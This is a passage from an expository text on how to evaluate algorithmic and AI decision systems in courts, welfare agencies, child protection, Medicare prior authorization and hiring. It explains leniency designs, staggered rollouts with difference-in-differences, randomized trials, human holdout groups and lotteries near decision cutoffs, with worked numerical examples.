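Competition can help too, since a firm gains by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which language models made the choices, and prices, capacities and ratings responded to them. The models' choices agreed strongly on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Competition doesn't correct a court's errors in this way, because no rival could profit by releasing the people the court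 wrongly detains.

The reply that applies best here is that one model can pool what many deciders know. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this may be impractical, because someone would have to collect each hiring manager's opinions. Pooling is easier for a court that has kept its judges' records, and it gives the AI model a better start. But in the two-option model, a greedy system can still settle on the worse option after a good start, and it then stops collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake.

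### The people who pay for variation

Variation among human deciders may produce evidence, but it also means that similar people get different treatment. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical. Arnold Kling's review for Econlib explains their three kinds. Level noise occurs when one judge is stricter overall than another. Pattern noise occurs when judges differ over which cases deserve severity, for example when one is hard on theft and another on drugs. Occasion noise occurs when the same judge decides differently on different days.

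Judges can differ greatly on the same case. In a 1977 survey of 47 judges, recommended sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days in jail to five years in prison. In a later experiment, 208 federal judges gave the same case an average sentence of seven years. Kahneman told UBS that two judges picked at random differed by four years on average, and called this "an intolerable lottery". An introduction to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021) gives the difference as 3.5 years, which would still be half the average sentence.

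The problem appears in records of real decisions as well as in experiments. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, report that release rates in New York City differed by nearly 25 percentage points between the most and least lenient fifths of judges. They also cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. TRAC (2016), which analyzes US immigration court records, found that an asylum seeker's chance of success typically differed by more than 56 percentage points depending on the judge. A typical applicant might have a 15 percent chance with one judge and 71 percent with another.

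Managers may not know how much their staff disagree. Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 executives how far apart they expected expert judgments to be, and the most common answer was 10 percent. When the researchers compared insurance underwriters' quotes, the median difference was 55 percent.

Much of this inconsistency is of little use to an auditor. Leniency designs rely on level noise, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that pattern noise is the largest kind in many systems, and pattern noise can violate monotonicity. Norris (2017) estimated in *Judicial Errors* that Canadian refugee judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed about 13 percent of them. A leniency design that compared two such judges could not use these disagreements, because it relies on differences in approval rates. Comparing judges within each type of case helps only if the records show what the judges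 disagree about.

An algorithm removes these differences if people follow it. Kling concludes that computers will take over more decisions, since reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave like machines. Ludwig and Mullainathan are more cautious, finding that many algorithms in criminal justice have been poorly built, and a faulty algorithm repeats its mistakes consistently. They recommend checking algorithms before deployment. Their methods include comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which depends on the inconsistency between judges that they criticize.

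### Whether the evidence justifies the unfairness

In the two-judge example, about 40 of the strict judge's 200 marginal defendants are out of work because they were assigned to that judge. A study of their records may help later defendants, but it does not help these 40.

A single model would treat these 400 marginal defendants across both courtrooms alike, but it could treat them all badly. If the model releases them all, none loses a job through detention, and if it detains them all, about 80 do. Suppose the court hears this many cases every year and does not yet know whether release helps. If it kept the two judges for another year, about 40 defendants would lose their jobs, compared with none under the better model and about 80 a year under the worse one until someone corrected it. One year of cases gives only a rough estimate of the effect, so the court might need several. This comparison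 can justify keeping both judges for a limited period to measure the effect, but not continuing to treat people inconsistently once the court has its answer.

Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, describes a Michigan judge who tossed a coin to decide where two children would spend Christmas Eve. The state's high court censured her, even though she had found the two sides' arguments equally compelling. Yet courts routinely assign judges by lottery, so chance also decides some cases.

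Samaha defends assigning judges by lottery partly because it continues a natural experiment on how judges behave. He also argues that it distributes the best judges fairly and respects the mix of judges produced by the appointments process. Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, opposes the lottery in federal appeals courts and would let the parties' preferences determine the judges, so that decisions varied less. Samaha objects that steering cases to popular judges would restrict the natural experiment.

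His defense assumes that judges will differ whatever a court does, in which case a lottery is a fair way to assign them. A court that can apply one model to everyone no longer has to accept those differences. Unlike a researcher who studies differences that already exist, a court that kept inconsistent judges in order to collect data would be choosing to run an experiment on defendants, without limiting who bears the risk or when it ends.

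Fairness itself can sometimes be a reason to use a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for deliberate randomness in some algorithmic decisions, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this view is influential but doubt that it extends to people with unequal claims, who may deserve the good in order of merit. The argument applies to a training program with too few places but not to bail, because a court can release both defendants when their claims are equal.

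Accidental unfairness is therefore hard to justify by what researchers learn from it, but that information still matters when a court decides how to end the unfairness. Samaha says the experiment's value is no reason to entrench randomization, but he recommends that reformers seriously consider alternatives before they discard a reliable source of information.

An alternative is to use two models, which would keep some variety without relying on human inconsistency. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. A court could assign each case at random to one of two such models, so that chance affected only the people on whom they disagree. But models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes, and the court would learn nothing from the lottery about people whom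 both models would detain.

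## Introducing the model in stages or by lottery

An agency rarely has to adopt a model everywhere at once. It can start in some offices, or use a lottery to choose which cases the model handles. An auditor can compare the old and new arrangements while both are running. Introducing the model this way is easier to justify than keeping inconsistent judges for research, because a large agency needs time to make the change anyway.

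A staggered rollout introduces a system in some places before others. Suppose a benefit agency has 40 offices. Twenty of them hand all their claims to a model in January, and the other 20 keep their caseworkers for another year. The auditor tracks the share of all decisions that a tribunal overturns on appeal within twelve months.

| Offices | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
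| Adopting the model | 12% | 11% | −1 point |
| Still waiting | 12% | 14% | +2 points |

effect of the model = (11 − 12) − (14 − 12) = −3 percentage points

The rate fell by 1 point in the adopting offices but rose by 2 points in the waiting offices, perhaps because a new law made claims harder to judge. If the rate in the adopting offices would also have risen to 14 percent without the model, the model lowered it by 3 points, rather than the 1 point seen by looking at those offices alone. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from another's. The groups don't need to start at the same level, so adopting offices that went from 9 to 8 percent would give the same estimate.

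### What has to be true for the estimate to hold

The main assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the model both groups of offices would have changed by the same amount. It fails if the agency starts with the offices whose backlogs are growing fastest, or with those whose managers are already improving things. An auditor can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, though this doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to. The auditor can also allow for some difference in trends. If the trends might have differed by up to 1 point, the effect lies between −4 and −2 points. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth have developed a formal version of this check, which can set the limit based on how much the groups' trends differed before the change.

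An agency can make the assumption much safer by using a lottery to set the order in which offices adopt the model. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. With 40 offices, the lottery will probably produce similar groups, but with four it may not.

The offices must also not react to the model before they adopt it. If caseworkers who know it is coming rush their last claims or leave early, the "before" figure is distorted. Adoption in one office must also not affect another. If the adopting offices lent experienced caseworkers to the waiting ones, the waiting offices would make fewer mistakes. Their error rate would then rise by less than 2 points, and the model would look less useful than it is.

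A tribunal corrects only the decisions that someone challenges, so the share of decisions overturned is the share appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeed. If 35 percent of claimants appeal and 40 percent of them win, 14 percent of decisions are overturned. If the model's letters are so hard to follow that only 27.5 percent appeal, and 40 percent of them still win, the share overturned is 11 percent. The whole 3-point drop would then come from fewer people appealing, not from better decisions. To rule this out, the auditor can have reviewers reread a random sample of decisions from both groups of offices, including those that nobody appealed, without telling the reviewers who or what made each decision.

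### Comparing late adopters with early ones

A year later, the waiting offices adopt the model too. Suppose that without the model the overturn rate would stay at 14 percent everywhere. The model lowers the rate by 3 percentage points in an office's first year of use and by 6 in the second, as staff learn to complete the files it reads.

| Offices | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 12% | 11% | 8% |
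| Late adopters | 12% | 14% | 11% |

Between years 1 and 2, the late adopters' rate falls by 3 points. The early adopters' rate also falls by 3 points, because the model is still improving their results. An auditor who used the early adopters as the comparison group would subtract one fall from the other, get zero, and conclude that the model had no effect on the late adopters. If the early adopters' rate had fallen by 4 points, the model would seem to have harmed the late adopters.

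Researchers made this mistake for a long time without noticing it. The usual regression gives every office and every year its own baseline and estimates a single effect of having the model. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this estimate is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons, including those that use earlier adopters as the comparison group. In this example, the regression averages the valid estimate of −3 with the misleading estimate of 0 and gives −1.5 points, although the true effect was never smaller than 3 points in size. Adding more offices of the same two kinds would not correct this error.

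Several newer estimators avoid the problem by never using an office that already has the model as a comparison. The one by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna calculates a separate effect for each wave of adopters in each year:

effect = (wave's rate now − wave's rate just before adoption) − (waiting offices' rate now − their rate in that same earlier year)

The auditor then averages these effects, for example by the number of years since adoption. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham proposed a similar correction for regressions that estimate how an effect changes over time. Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess instead fit the office and year baselines using only periods without the model, predict what each adopting office's rate would have been without it, and subtract that prediction from the actual rate. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille compare offices that have just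 switched with offices that have not. All these methods still require parallel trends.

They also need offices that don't have the model yet. In the example, the auditor can't estimate the early adopters' second-year effect because every office has the model by then. If a third group had kept its caseworkers, and its rate had risen from 12 to 14 percent and stayed there, the auditor could have estimated both effects in year 2: (8 − 12) − (14 − 12) = −6 points for the early adopters and (11 − 14) − (14 − 14) = −3 points for the late ones.

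The comparison between offices ends when the last one adopts the model. The auditor can keep following people whose claims the agency decided before then, perhaps for years. But if the vendor later updates the model, or a recession changes who applies, no office will still be using caseworkers, so the auditor can't observe how they would have handled the new claims. If the agency is under pressure to finish quickly, the comparison may last only a few months.

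Even a long rollout measures the effect of changing the whole system, including quicker letters and whatever the displaced staff now do. It doesn't show what would have happened in any single case under a different decision. Suppose a court's model and its judges both release 70 percent of defendants but choose partly different people, and misconduct is 2 percentage points lower where the model decides. The court has learned that the model selects better than its judges, but it still can't tell whether a particular detained man would have returned to court if released. It also can't estimate how detention affects people's jobs, because equal release rates again make the formula's denominator zero.

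### Choosing what to randomize

A lottery can assign the model, or access to a tool, to individual cases, officials, offices or whole regions. Randomizing cases gives the most precise estimate for a given number of decisions. It works well when the model decides alone and the cases don't influence one another. When the model helps officials decide, the same official handles some cases with it and some without, and may apply lessons from one kind to the other.

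If the lottery assigns the tool to officials, each of them works in one way throughout, but a small agency may have few officials to assign. Randomizing offices also captures effects on queues, staffing and management. The price is that claims within an office resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent claims. Statisticians describe the loss with

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

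where m is the number of cases per office and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same office. With 500 claims in each of 40 offices and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 6. The 20,000 claims are then worth about 3,300 independent ones. Adding offices helps far more than adding claims to each office.

Regions are the right unit for assigning the model when people outside the agency will adapt to it. For example, doctors who need approval for a treatment may stop proposing it to any patient, and a lottery among individual requests would miss patients whose doctors never made a request. But a country has few regions, so one unusual region can dominate the result.

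### Two trials of access to a tool

The Dane County trial of a bail risk score randomized cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain why this design can show whether the score improved the judge's decisions, even though nobody sees how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose, as an invented example, that each arm of the trial has 1,000 hearings.

| Decision and conduct | Judge without score | Judge with score |
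|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 560 | 570 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

With the score, the judge made 10 more mistakes of leniency. The lottery also ensures that, apart from chance, the two arms contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 10 more of them received one, 10 fewer of them needlessly faced cash bail. The score therefore left the total number of mistakes unchanged:

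change in mistakes = (150 − 140) − (570 − 560) = 0

The auditor gets this answer without learning how many of the 300 cash bail decisions were mistaken. However, the method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about a bad score and the defendant changed his behavior because of it, the calculation would fail.

In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation a little more often after seeing it, but the judge's decisions did not significantly improve, and the misclassification rate stayed the same. No arm of the trial let the formula decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate ranges for how it would have performed. The ranges still showed that the formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have committed no offense without it.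 They also report worse performance for a large language model. An algorithm did better than most judges in a mid-Atlantic city, but that comparison held each judge's release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County formula was harsher than the judge. The Dane County results are also interim and cover only that county.

The results were better in a trial of a child protection tool. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning to review new reports, and they sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and gave the teams access to the tool for a random subset of the reported families. The tool used records the workers could already see to score each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20.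 Workers could choose whether to consult it, and they did so in at least 73 percent of decisions.

Injury-related hospitalizations fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, among children whose teams had the tool, which implies a rate of about 21 percent in the comparison group. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm when the teams had the tool. Black children faced less excess investigation, without a measurable increase in harm.

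Grimon and Mills could measure this because they linked the reports to statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. An agency that relied on its investigators' findings would have had outcomes only for the children it investigated. Hospital records also have gaps, because much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, but those gaps do not depend directly on the team's decision.

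The trial gives little support for replacing the social workers. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool helped by summarizing the family's history, which left workers free to concentrate on the new allegation. Workers with the tool also recognized that some children with high scores were at low risk. Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone under best-case assumptions. Workers using the tool compared favorably, though the estimates of child harm were imprecise. A trial that included an arm without social workers would test replacement directly, but few child protection agencies would accept one.

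### Officials who respond to the trial itself

Both trials assume that giving an official the tool in one case doesn't change what the official does in the next. Raji and Liu (2025) question this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They report that only one judge took part in the Dane County trial, seeing the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. People like to decide consistently, so the judge might have ignored a score that was missing half the time. The judge might also have learned from the scored cases what to look for in the others.

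In Raji and Liu's simple model of neglect, a judge follows the recommendations only if the share of past cases that came with one exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 60 percent. In a trial that provides recommendations in half the cases, the judge never follows them, and the researchers find no effect. If the court then provides them in every case, the judge starts to follow them every time. The trial would have correctly measured the effect of providing recommendations in half the cases, but its result would not show the effect of providing them in all cases.

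In Raji and Liu's other models, a judge becomes less attentive after seeing too many high-risk warnings or after seeing the tool make mistakes. The trial's designers affect both, because they choose the cutoff for a warning and the version of the tool. Raji and Liu simulate the consequences, starting from the Dane County data. They did not measure real judges' responses, so the simulations show only that the problem could be large.

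An agency can measure the trial's effect on officials. It can assign judges by lottery to three groups, which see the score in a quarter, half or all of their cases. In the first two groups, a lottery also decides which cases show the score. If judges follow the score more readily when they see it more often, the results from the group that sees it in every case are the best guide to a complete rollout. This two-level design needs many judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues had only one, so they limited their analysis to first arrests to make it less likely that one case would influence another.

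When a model decides alone, no caseworker is there to tire of its warnings. But the caseworkers in the other arm may change how they work, especially if the model takes over so many claims that they have twice as long for each remaining one.

### Medicare's prior authorization pilot

In January 2026, Medicare began a large pilot organized by region. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) covers treatments such as epidural steroid injections for back pain and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Doctors can ask for approval in advance, or provide the treatment and face a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) hired a technology company for each state in the pilot, and its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* lists them. The contractors in the last column process ordinary Medicare claims.

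| State | Vendor reviewing requests | Medicare claims contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Noridian |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Novitas |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | CGS |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Novitas |
| Texas | Cohere Health | Novitas |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Noridian |

The vendors may approve requests automatically, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says a clinician must review every refusal. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

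CMS did not choose the states by lottery. According to its official notice, *Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), CMS looked for contractor regions containing both pilot states and suitable comparison states. This makes sense for a difference-in-differences analysis, because states under the same contractor share more of their claims processing. CMS also favored states with the highest spending on the selected services. This provides more data, but spending that was unusually high for a year or two may fall even without a pilot.

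In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS promises an independent, federally funded evaluation of the pilot's effect on total cost and quality of care, but doesn't name a statistical method. For its own monitoring, CMS may track hospitalizations, emergency visits, deaths and the use of substitute treatments, such as new prescriptions for pain medication. In June 2026, CMS's page about the pilot had no evaluation results.

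Outside researchers published the first estimate in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* describes how Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared monthly use of the services in the six states with use in the rest of the country. They used electronic health records from the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other services by about 20 percent.

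The researchers also examined services that CMS had planned to include but then left out, and found no significant change in their use in the pilot states. This makes it less likely that the result is explained by some other local change or by unusually high spending returning to normal. The estimate is good early evidence that the pilot reduced use of the services it covers.

The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, and the effect on other services fell from 21 to 18 percent. Neprash and colleagues suggest that doctors were learning the requirements or that the process was stabilizing. Some treatments may also have been delayed rather than cancelled. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March about backlogs, missing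 paperwork and patterns of denials. Doctors might also have given some treatments early, at the end of 2025, since CMS had announced the pilot that summer. A rise in treatments in the pilot states just before the launch would show this.

A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought the letters to light. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) covers an earlier release of about 1,000 pages and describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes a further release of more than 800 pages. These records are strong evidence that the launch went badly in places, but without a count of similar problems in other states, they can't show how much harm the pilot caused.

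Nor can the fall in use show whether patients lost treatment they needed. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Neprash as calling this "the key question we can’t yet answer". Comparison states could help answer it on average. Suppose 100,000 patients in the pilot states would normally have had injections, and 15,000 of them now do not. If hospitalizations among the 100,000 rise by 0.3 percentage points relative to similar patients elsewhere, the implied effect on those who went without is

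0.3 / 0.15 = 2 percentage points

This division assumes that the pilot affects patients only by stopping treatments. The result would be too large if long waits also harmed some patients who eventually got their injections. Ordinary differences between states could also easily mask an increase of 0.3 points.

The bigger weakness for studying AI is that the comparison states mostly don't require advance approval for these services. The pilot introduces that requirement, AI, and vendors who earn a share of the savings on the same day, so even a perfect evaluation would measure only their combined effect. To isolate the effect of the AI, CMS would need some states or some randomly chosen requests in which staff applied the same rules without it. The pilot also can't separate a vendor's effect from its state's, because each state has only one vendor. If Texas had two vendors and a lottery divided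 the requests between them, CMS could compare the vendors fairly. Researchers could also use any difference in the vendors' approval rates to estimate the effect of the treatments, as in a leniency design.

CMS's formula for paying the vendors is a poor substitute for such a comparison. CMS counts savings from requests that the vendor refused and that never led to a paid claim, then subtracts the share that Medicare would probably have refused anyway. If the claims contractors used to deny 3 percent of claims for a service as medically unnecessary, CMS reduces the savings by 3 percent. But the formula leaves out treatments that doctors stopped requesting, which may account for much of the decline, and it counts a refusal as a saving even if the patient then needed more expensive care.

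CMS also plans to exempt doctors who nearly always win approval, and it may add services in later years. An evaluator will need the dates of both changes, because the later pilot will differ from the one that Neprash and colleagues measured. Political decisions could also end the comparison between pilot and non-pilot states, either by repealing the pilot or by expanding it nationwide. In July 2026, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to stop the pilot, according to Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

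### Keeping some cases for people

An agency can keep comparing the model with human deciders after the rollout by permanently sending a small random share of new cases to humans. Suppose the benefit agency handles 100,000 claims a year and a lottery sends 5,000 of them to caseworkers. If tribunals overturn 14 percent of the caseworkers' decisions and 11 percent of the model's, the 3-point difference has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1 point. If caseworkers received only 500 claims, the margin would be about 3 points, as large as the difference.

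The group would let the agency check whether the model still does better after an update, a new law or a change in who applies. It would also keep some staff in practice in case the model fails and people have to take over. However, claimants in the group may get worse decisions. If the caseworkers really do worse by 3 percentage points, 5,000 claims a year would lead to 150 more overturned decisions than if the model had decided them. The agency can limit this harm by holding a new lottery for each claim, so that nobody stays in the group, and by making the group no larger than the audit needs. It should also decide in advance how much worse the group's results may get before it shrinks or closes the group.

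The caseworkers must not see the model's output, and they need a normal workload and a normal mix of claims. If the agency gives them only its oldest files, or assigns only its newest employees to the group, the comparison will make the model look better than it is. Over the years, the caseworkers' decisions may still drift toward the model's, for instance if their training materials come to rely on cases the model decided.

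Leaving only a small share of cases to humans gives much weaker evidence about the effect of a decision. In the two-judge example, the estimated effect of release on employment had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If the court kept the same two judges for a random tenth of its 2,000 defendants, a year's cases would give a margin of more than 60 points. The court would need ten years of cases to regain the original precision, and the judges would have to keep differing from each other as much as they did before.

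The human group becomes more useful if the agency also runs the model on that group's cases, without showing the deciders the output, and saves the results. Suppose a court sends 500 defendants a year to judges, and the model would have detained 150 of them. If the judges release 60 of those 150, the court can see how those 60 behave and use their records to correct a model that would otherwise be trained only on defendants it released. The 60 are not a random sample of the people the model would detain, because the judges chose them, and the court still learns nothing about how the other 90 would have behaved.

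## Deciding some close cases at random

The operator of a model can create variation without any human deciders by having a few cases decided at random. The model decides the clear cases, and a computer draws lots when the score is close to the line between release and detention. This restores the kind of comparison that randomly assigning cases to strict and lenient judges used to provide.

### Setting up the draw

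Suppose a court's model ranks 10,000 defendants a year by risk and releases the safest 7,000. The court instead flips a coin for each of the 1,000 cases closest to the cutoff, which are the 500 riskiest people the model would release and the 500 least risky people it would detain. About half of the 1,000 go free, so the court still releases about 7,000 people.

A wider band gives the auditor more cases but includes people for whom the model's forecast is clearer. Near the line, a wrong decision does little harm. Suppose risks in the band run from 22 to 28 percent. The lottery frees about 250 people the model would have detained. At an average risk of 26.5 percent, about 66 of them commit misconduct. The lottery also detains about 250 people the model would have released, of whom about 59 would have committed misconduct. If the forecasts are right, the lottery therefore adds about seven cases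 of misconduct a year.

The court could instead define the band by how easily each decision might have gone the other way. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, retrained a model 11 times on random samples half the size of its training data. Anyone all 11 versions would select gets the resource, while those selected by only some versions enter a lottery, with a better chance the more versions chose them.

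Some cases should never enter the draw, such as when a defendant has threatened a particular person. The software must exclude these cases beforehand, using facts already on file. If staff could remove people after seeing the result, they would probably detain the most worrying of those drawn for release, and the people left in the release group would look safer than those drawn for detention. When a judge overrides a draw, the auditor should still count the person in the group that the draw assigned. The auditor should then divide the gap in outcomes between the two groups by the gap in their release rates. If judges override a tenth of the draws in each direction, the release rates differ by 80 percentage points instead of 100, and the standard error rises by a quarter.

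For every case in the band, the court should record the score, the decision the model would have made, the chance of each decision, the number drawn, the software version and what actually happened. An auditor can later use the recorded chances to test rules the court never used. Staff must not be able to repeat a draw until they like the result. As one safeguard, the court can give an outside body the seed, the number from which the computer generates all its draws, before any cases arrive. That body can then reproduce every draw.

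The court also needs a stopping rule that sets a number of cases, an end date and a limit on harm. If there is no real difference, someone who checks the results five times and stops at the first difference significant at the 5 percent level still has about a 14 percent chance of finding one. Requiring significance at about the 1.6 percent level on each check brings the overall chance back to 5 percent. Checks on slow outcomes may come too late. If the court measures employment after a year, for example, it will have finished the draw before it has any results, so it has to base its limit on harm on something quicker, such as new arrests. The court should also state in the rule what it will do with the answer, because otherwise defendants may bear the risk for nothing.

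### Why a lottery needs fewer cases than two judges

With 500 people drawn for release and 500 for detention, the standard error of the difference in employment is

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when half the people have jobs, which is the least favorable case. The 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points either way. The study would easily detect an effect of 20 points but could miss one of 4 points.

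Two judges who differ on a fifth of cases need about 25,000 cases to match this. Each judge hears 12,500, and dividing by 0.2 again multiplies the error by five:

5 × √(0.25/12,500 + 0.25/12,500) = 0.032

Of the 25,000 defendants, only 5,000 get a decision that depends on the judge. The other 20,000 add random variation to the two employment rates but no information about the effect. The auditor can't exclude them, because no one knows which defendants the other judge would have treated differently. In the lottery, the auditor knows which 1,000 people were in the draw and can ignore everyone else. If the auditor could also identify the judges' 5,000 marginal cases, the standard error would be only 1.4 points.

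The lottery also needs fewer assumptions. It changes only the release decision, whereas a lenient judge may also appoint more public defenders. If everyone follows the draw, the estimate doesn't require monotonicity either.

However, the two methods may measure the effect on different people. The lottery covers the tenth of defendants nearest the model's cutoff. The judges' records measure the effect on the fifth of defendants about whom the judges disagree, and the model might place some of them far from its cutoff. If release most helps people accused of minor offenses, and the judges disagree mainly about them, the judges' records could show a larger effect than the lottery without either estimate being wrong.

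A court can reduce how often the lottery changes the model's decisions if it accepts a less precise answer. It could give each person in the band an 80 percent chance of the decision the model recommends. It could also hold the lottery only among the 500 people the model would detain, so that no one the model would release goes to jail because of the lottery.

| Lottery | Decisions changed from the model's choice | Standard error |
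|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for all 1,000 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 80 percent chance of the model's choice | 200 | 4.0 points |
| Coin flip only for the 500 the model would detain | 250, all releases | 4.5 points |

In the 80 percent version, most of the people released are on the safer side of the line, so the auditor must compare people on the same side before averaging. The release-only lottery measures the effect just past the line, which a court needs to know if it is considering releasing more people.

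### A small chance for everyone

A lottery limited to a band near the line gives no direct evidence about people far from it. A court could learn about them by giving every defendant whom the model would detain a 1 in 100 chance of release. Of 3,000 such people, about 30 would go free. Suppose 10 of those 30 commit misconduct, as do 16 percent of the 7,000 people released in the ordinary way. The estimated average risk for all defendants is then about 21 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Without the lottery, the court would know only that the average is between 11.2 and 41.2 percent.

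This is a lot of information from 30 people, and unlike the worst-case range, the margin shrinks as cases accumulate. But the 30 may include the defendants whom the model rates as most dangerous. If the court excludes them, it still can't observe how they would have behaved. The reverse lottery would be even harder to defend, because it would jail some of the safest defendants to measure what jail does to them.

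### Favoring the cases a model knows least about

Companies often explore by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each score, rather than by using a lottery. Suppose two job applicants each have a predicted 20 percent chance of being hired if interviewed. One resembles hundreds of past interviewees, so the plausible range is 18 to 22 percent. The other has an unusual background, so the range is 5 to 35 percent. An upper confidence bound algorithm ranks applicants by the top of the range, so it picks the unusual one. If that applicant does well, the algorithm will rate similar people more highly.

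Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They estimated that the firm would hire 27 percent of the applicants such an algorithm chose for interview, compared with 10 percent of those chosen by the firm's own screeners. An ordinary predictive model did slightly better, at 32 percent, but only 4.2 percent of the applicants it chose were Black or Hispanic, compared with 9.4 percent for the screeners and 24.3 percent for the exploring algorithm.

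Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which is reasonable because the screeners saw little else. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and those chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that the screeners weren't relying on valuable information missing from the data. A firm with a single automated screener could not repeat that check. The simulation gives weaker evidence about how much the algorithm would learn over time, because the algorithm could learn only from applicants the firm had interviewed.

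The bonus has a serious drawback for an auditor because the algorithm still always makes the same choice when given the same data. Each applicant's propensity is therefore either 0 or 1, so a firm that wants to measure the effect of an interview also needs a lottery.

### Switching between equally accurate models

Another option is to assign each case at random to one of two equally accurate models. If the models disagree about 8 percent of 10,000 defendants, the random assignment determines the decision in 800 cases. The auditor can find those cases by running both models on every file. With 800 cases, the standard error on an estimated employment effect is about 3.5 percentage points.

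This works only if differences between the models affect the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models in the same way, one from a single year of past admissions and the other from two years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 on their chance of admission. The models were similarly accurate, but their scores differed for 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants. The average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random, and then made the decision themselves.

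Showing the officers the higher of an applicant's two scores raised the applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error, 0.33), which is consistent with no effect. The result rules out an effect much larger than one point. But only about 4 percent of applicants with differing scores were admitted, so the officers could still have favored higher scores enough to raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

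Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers paid little attention to the score or relied on it while discounting small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers also read essays and recommendations. A caseworker with a quota and a recommended decision might follow the software more closely.

The finding is reassuring for applicants, because their admission apparently didn't depend much on which model the university used. But it also means that this lottery couldn't be used to measure how admission affects people. With a gap of 0.42 percentage points in admission rates, an estimate of the effect on employment would have a standard error of about 200 percentage points, even with 14,305 applicants. An agency that wants to use two models as an instrument should first check how often the choice of model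 changes the final decision. When a model decides alone, the choice changes the decision in every case that the two models place on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long chosen some audits at random. It chooses most audits by looking for signs of unpaid tax, which creates a selective labels problem. Its National Research Program therefore adds a random sample of taxpayers, drawn from groups defined by income and other characteristics. Examiners check each sampled return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas that select ordinary audits.

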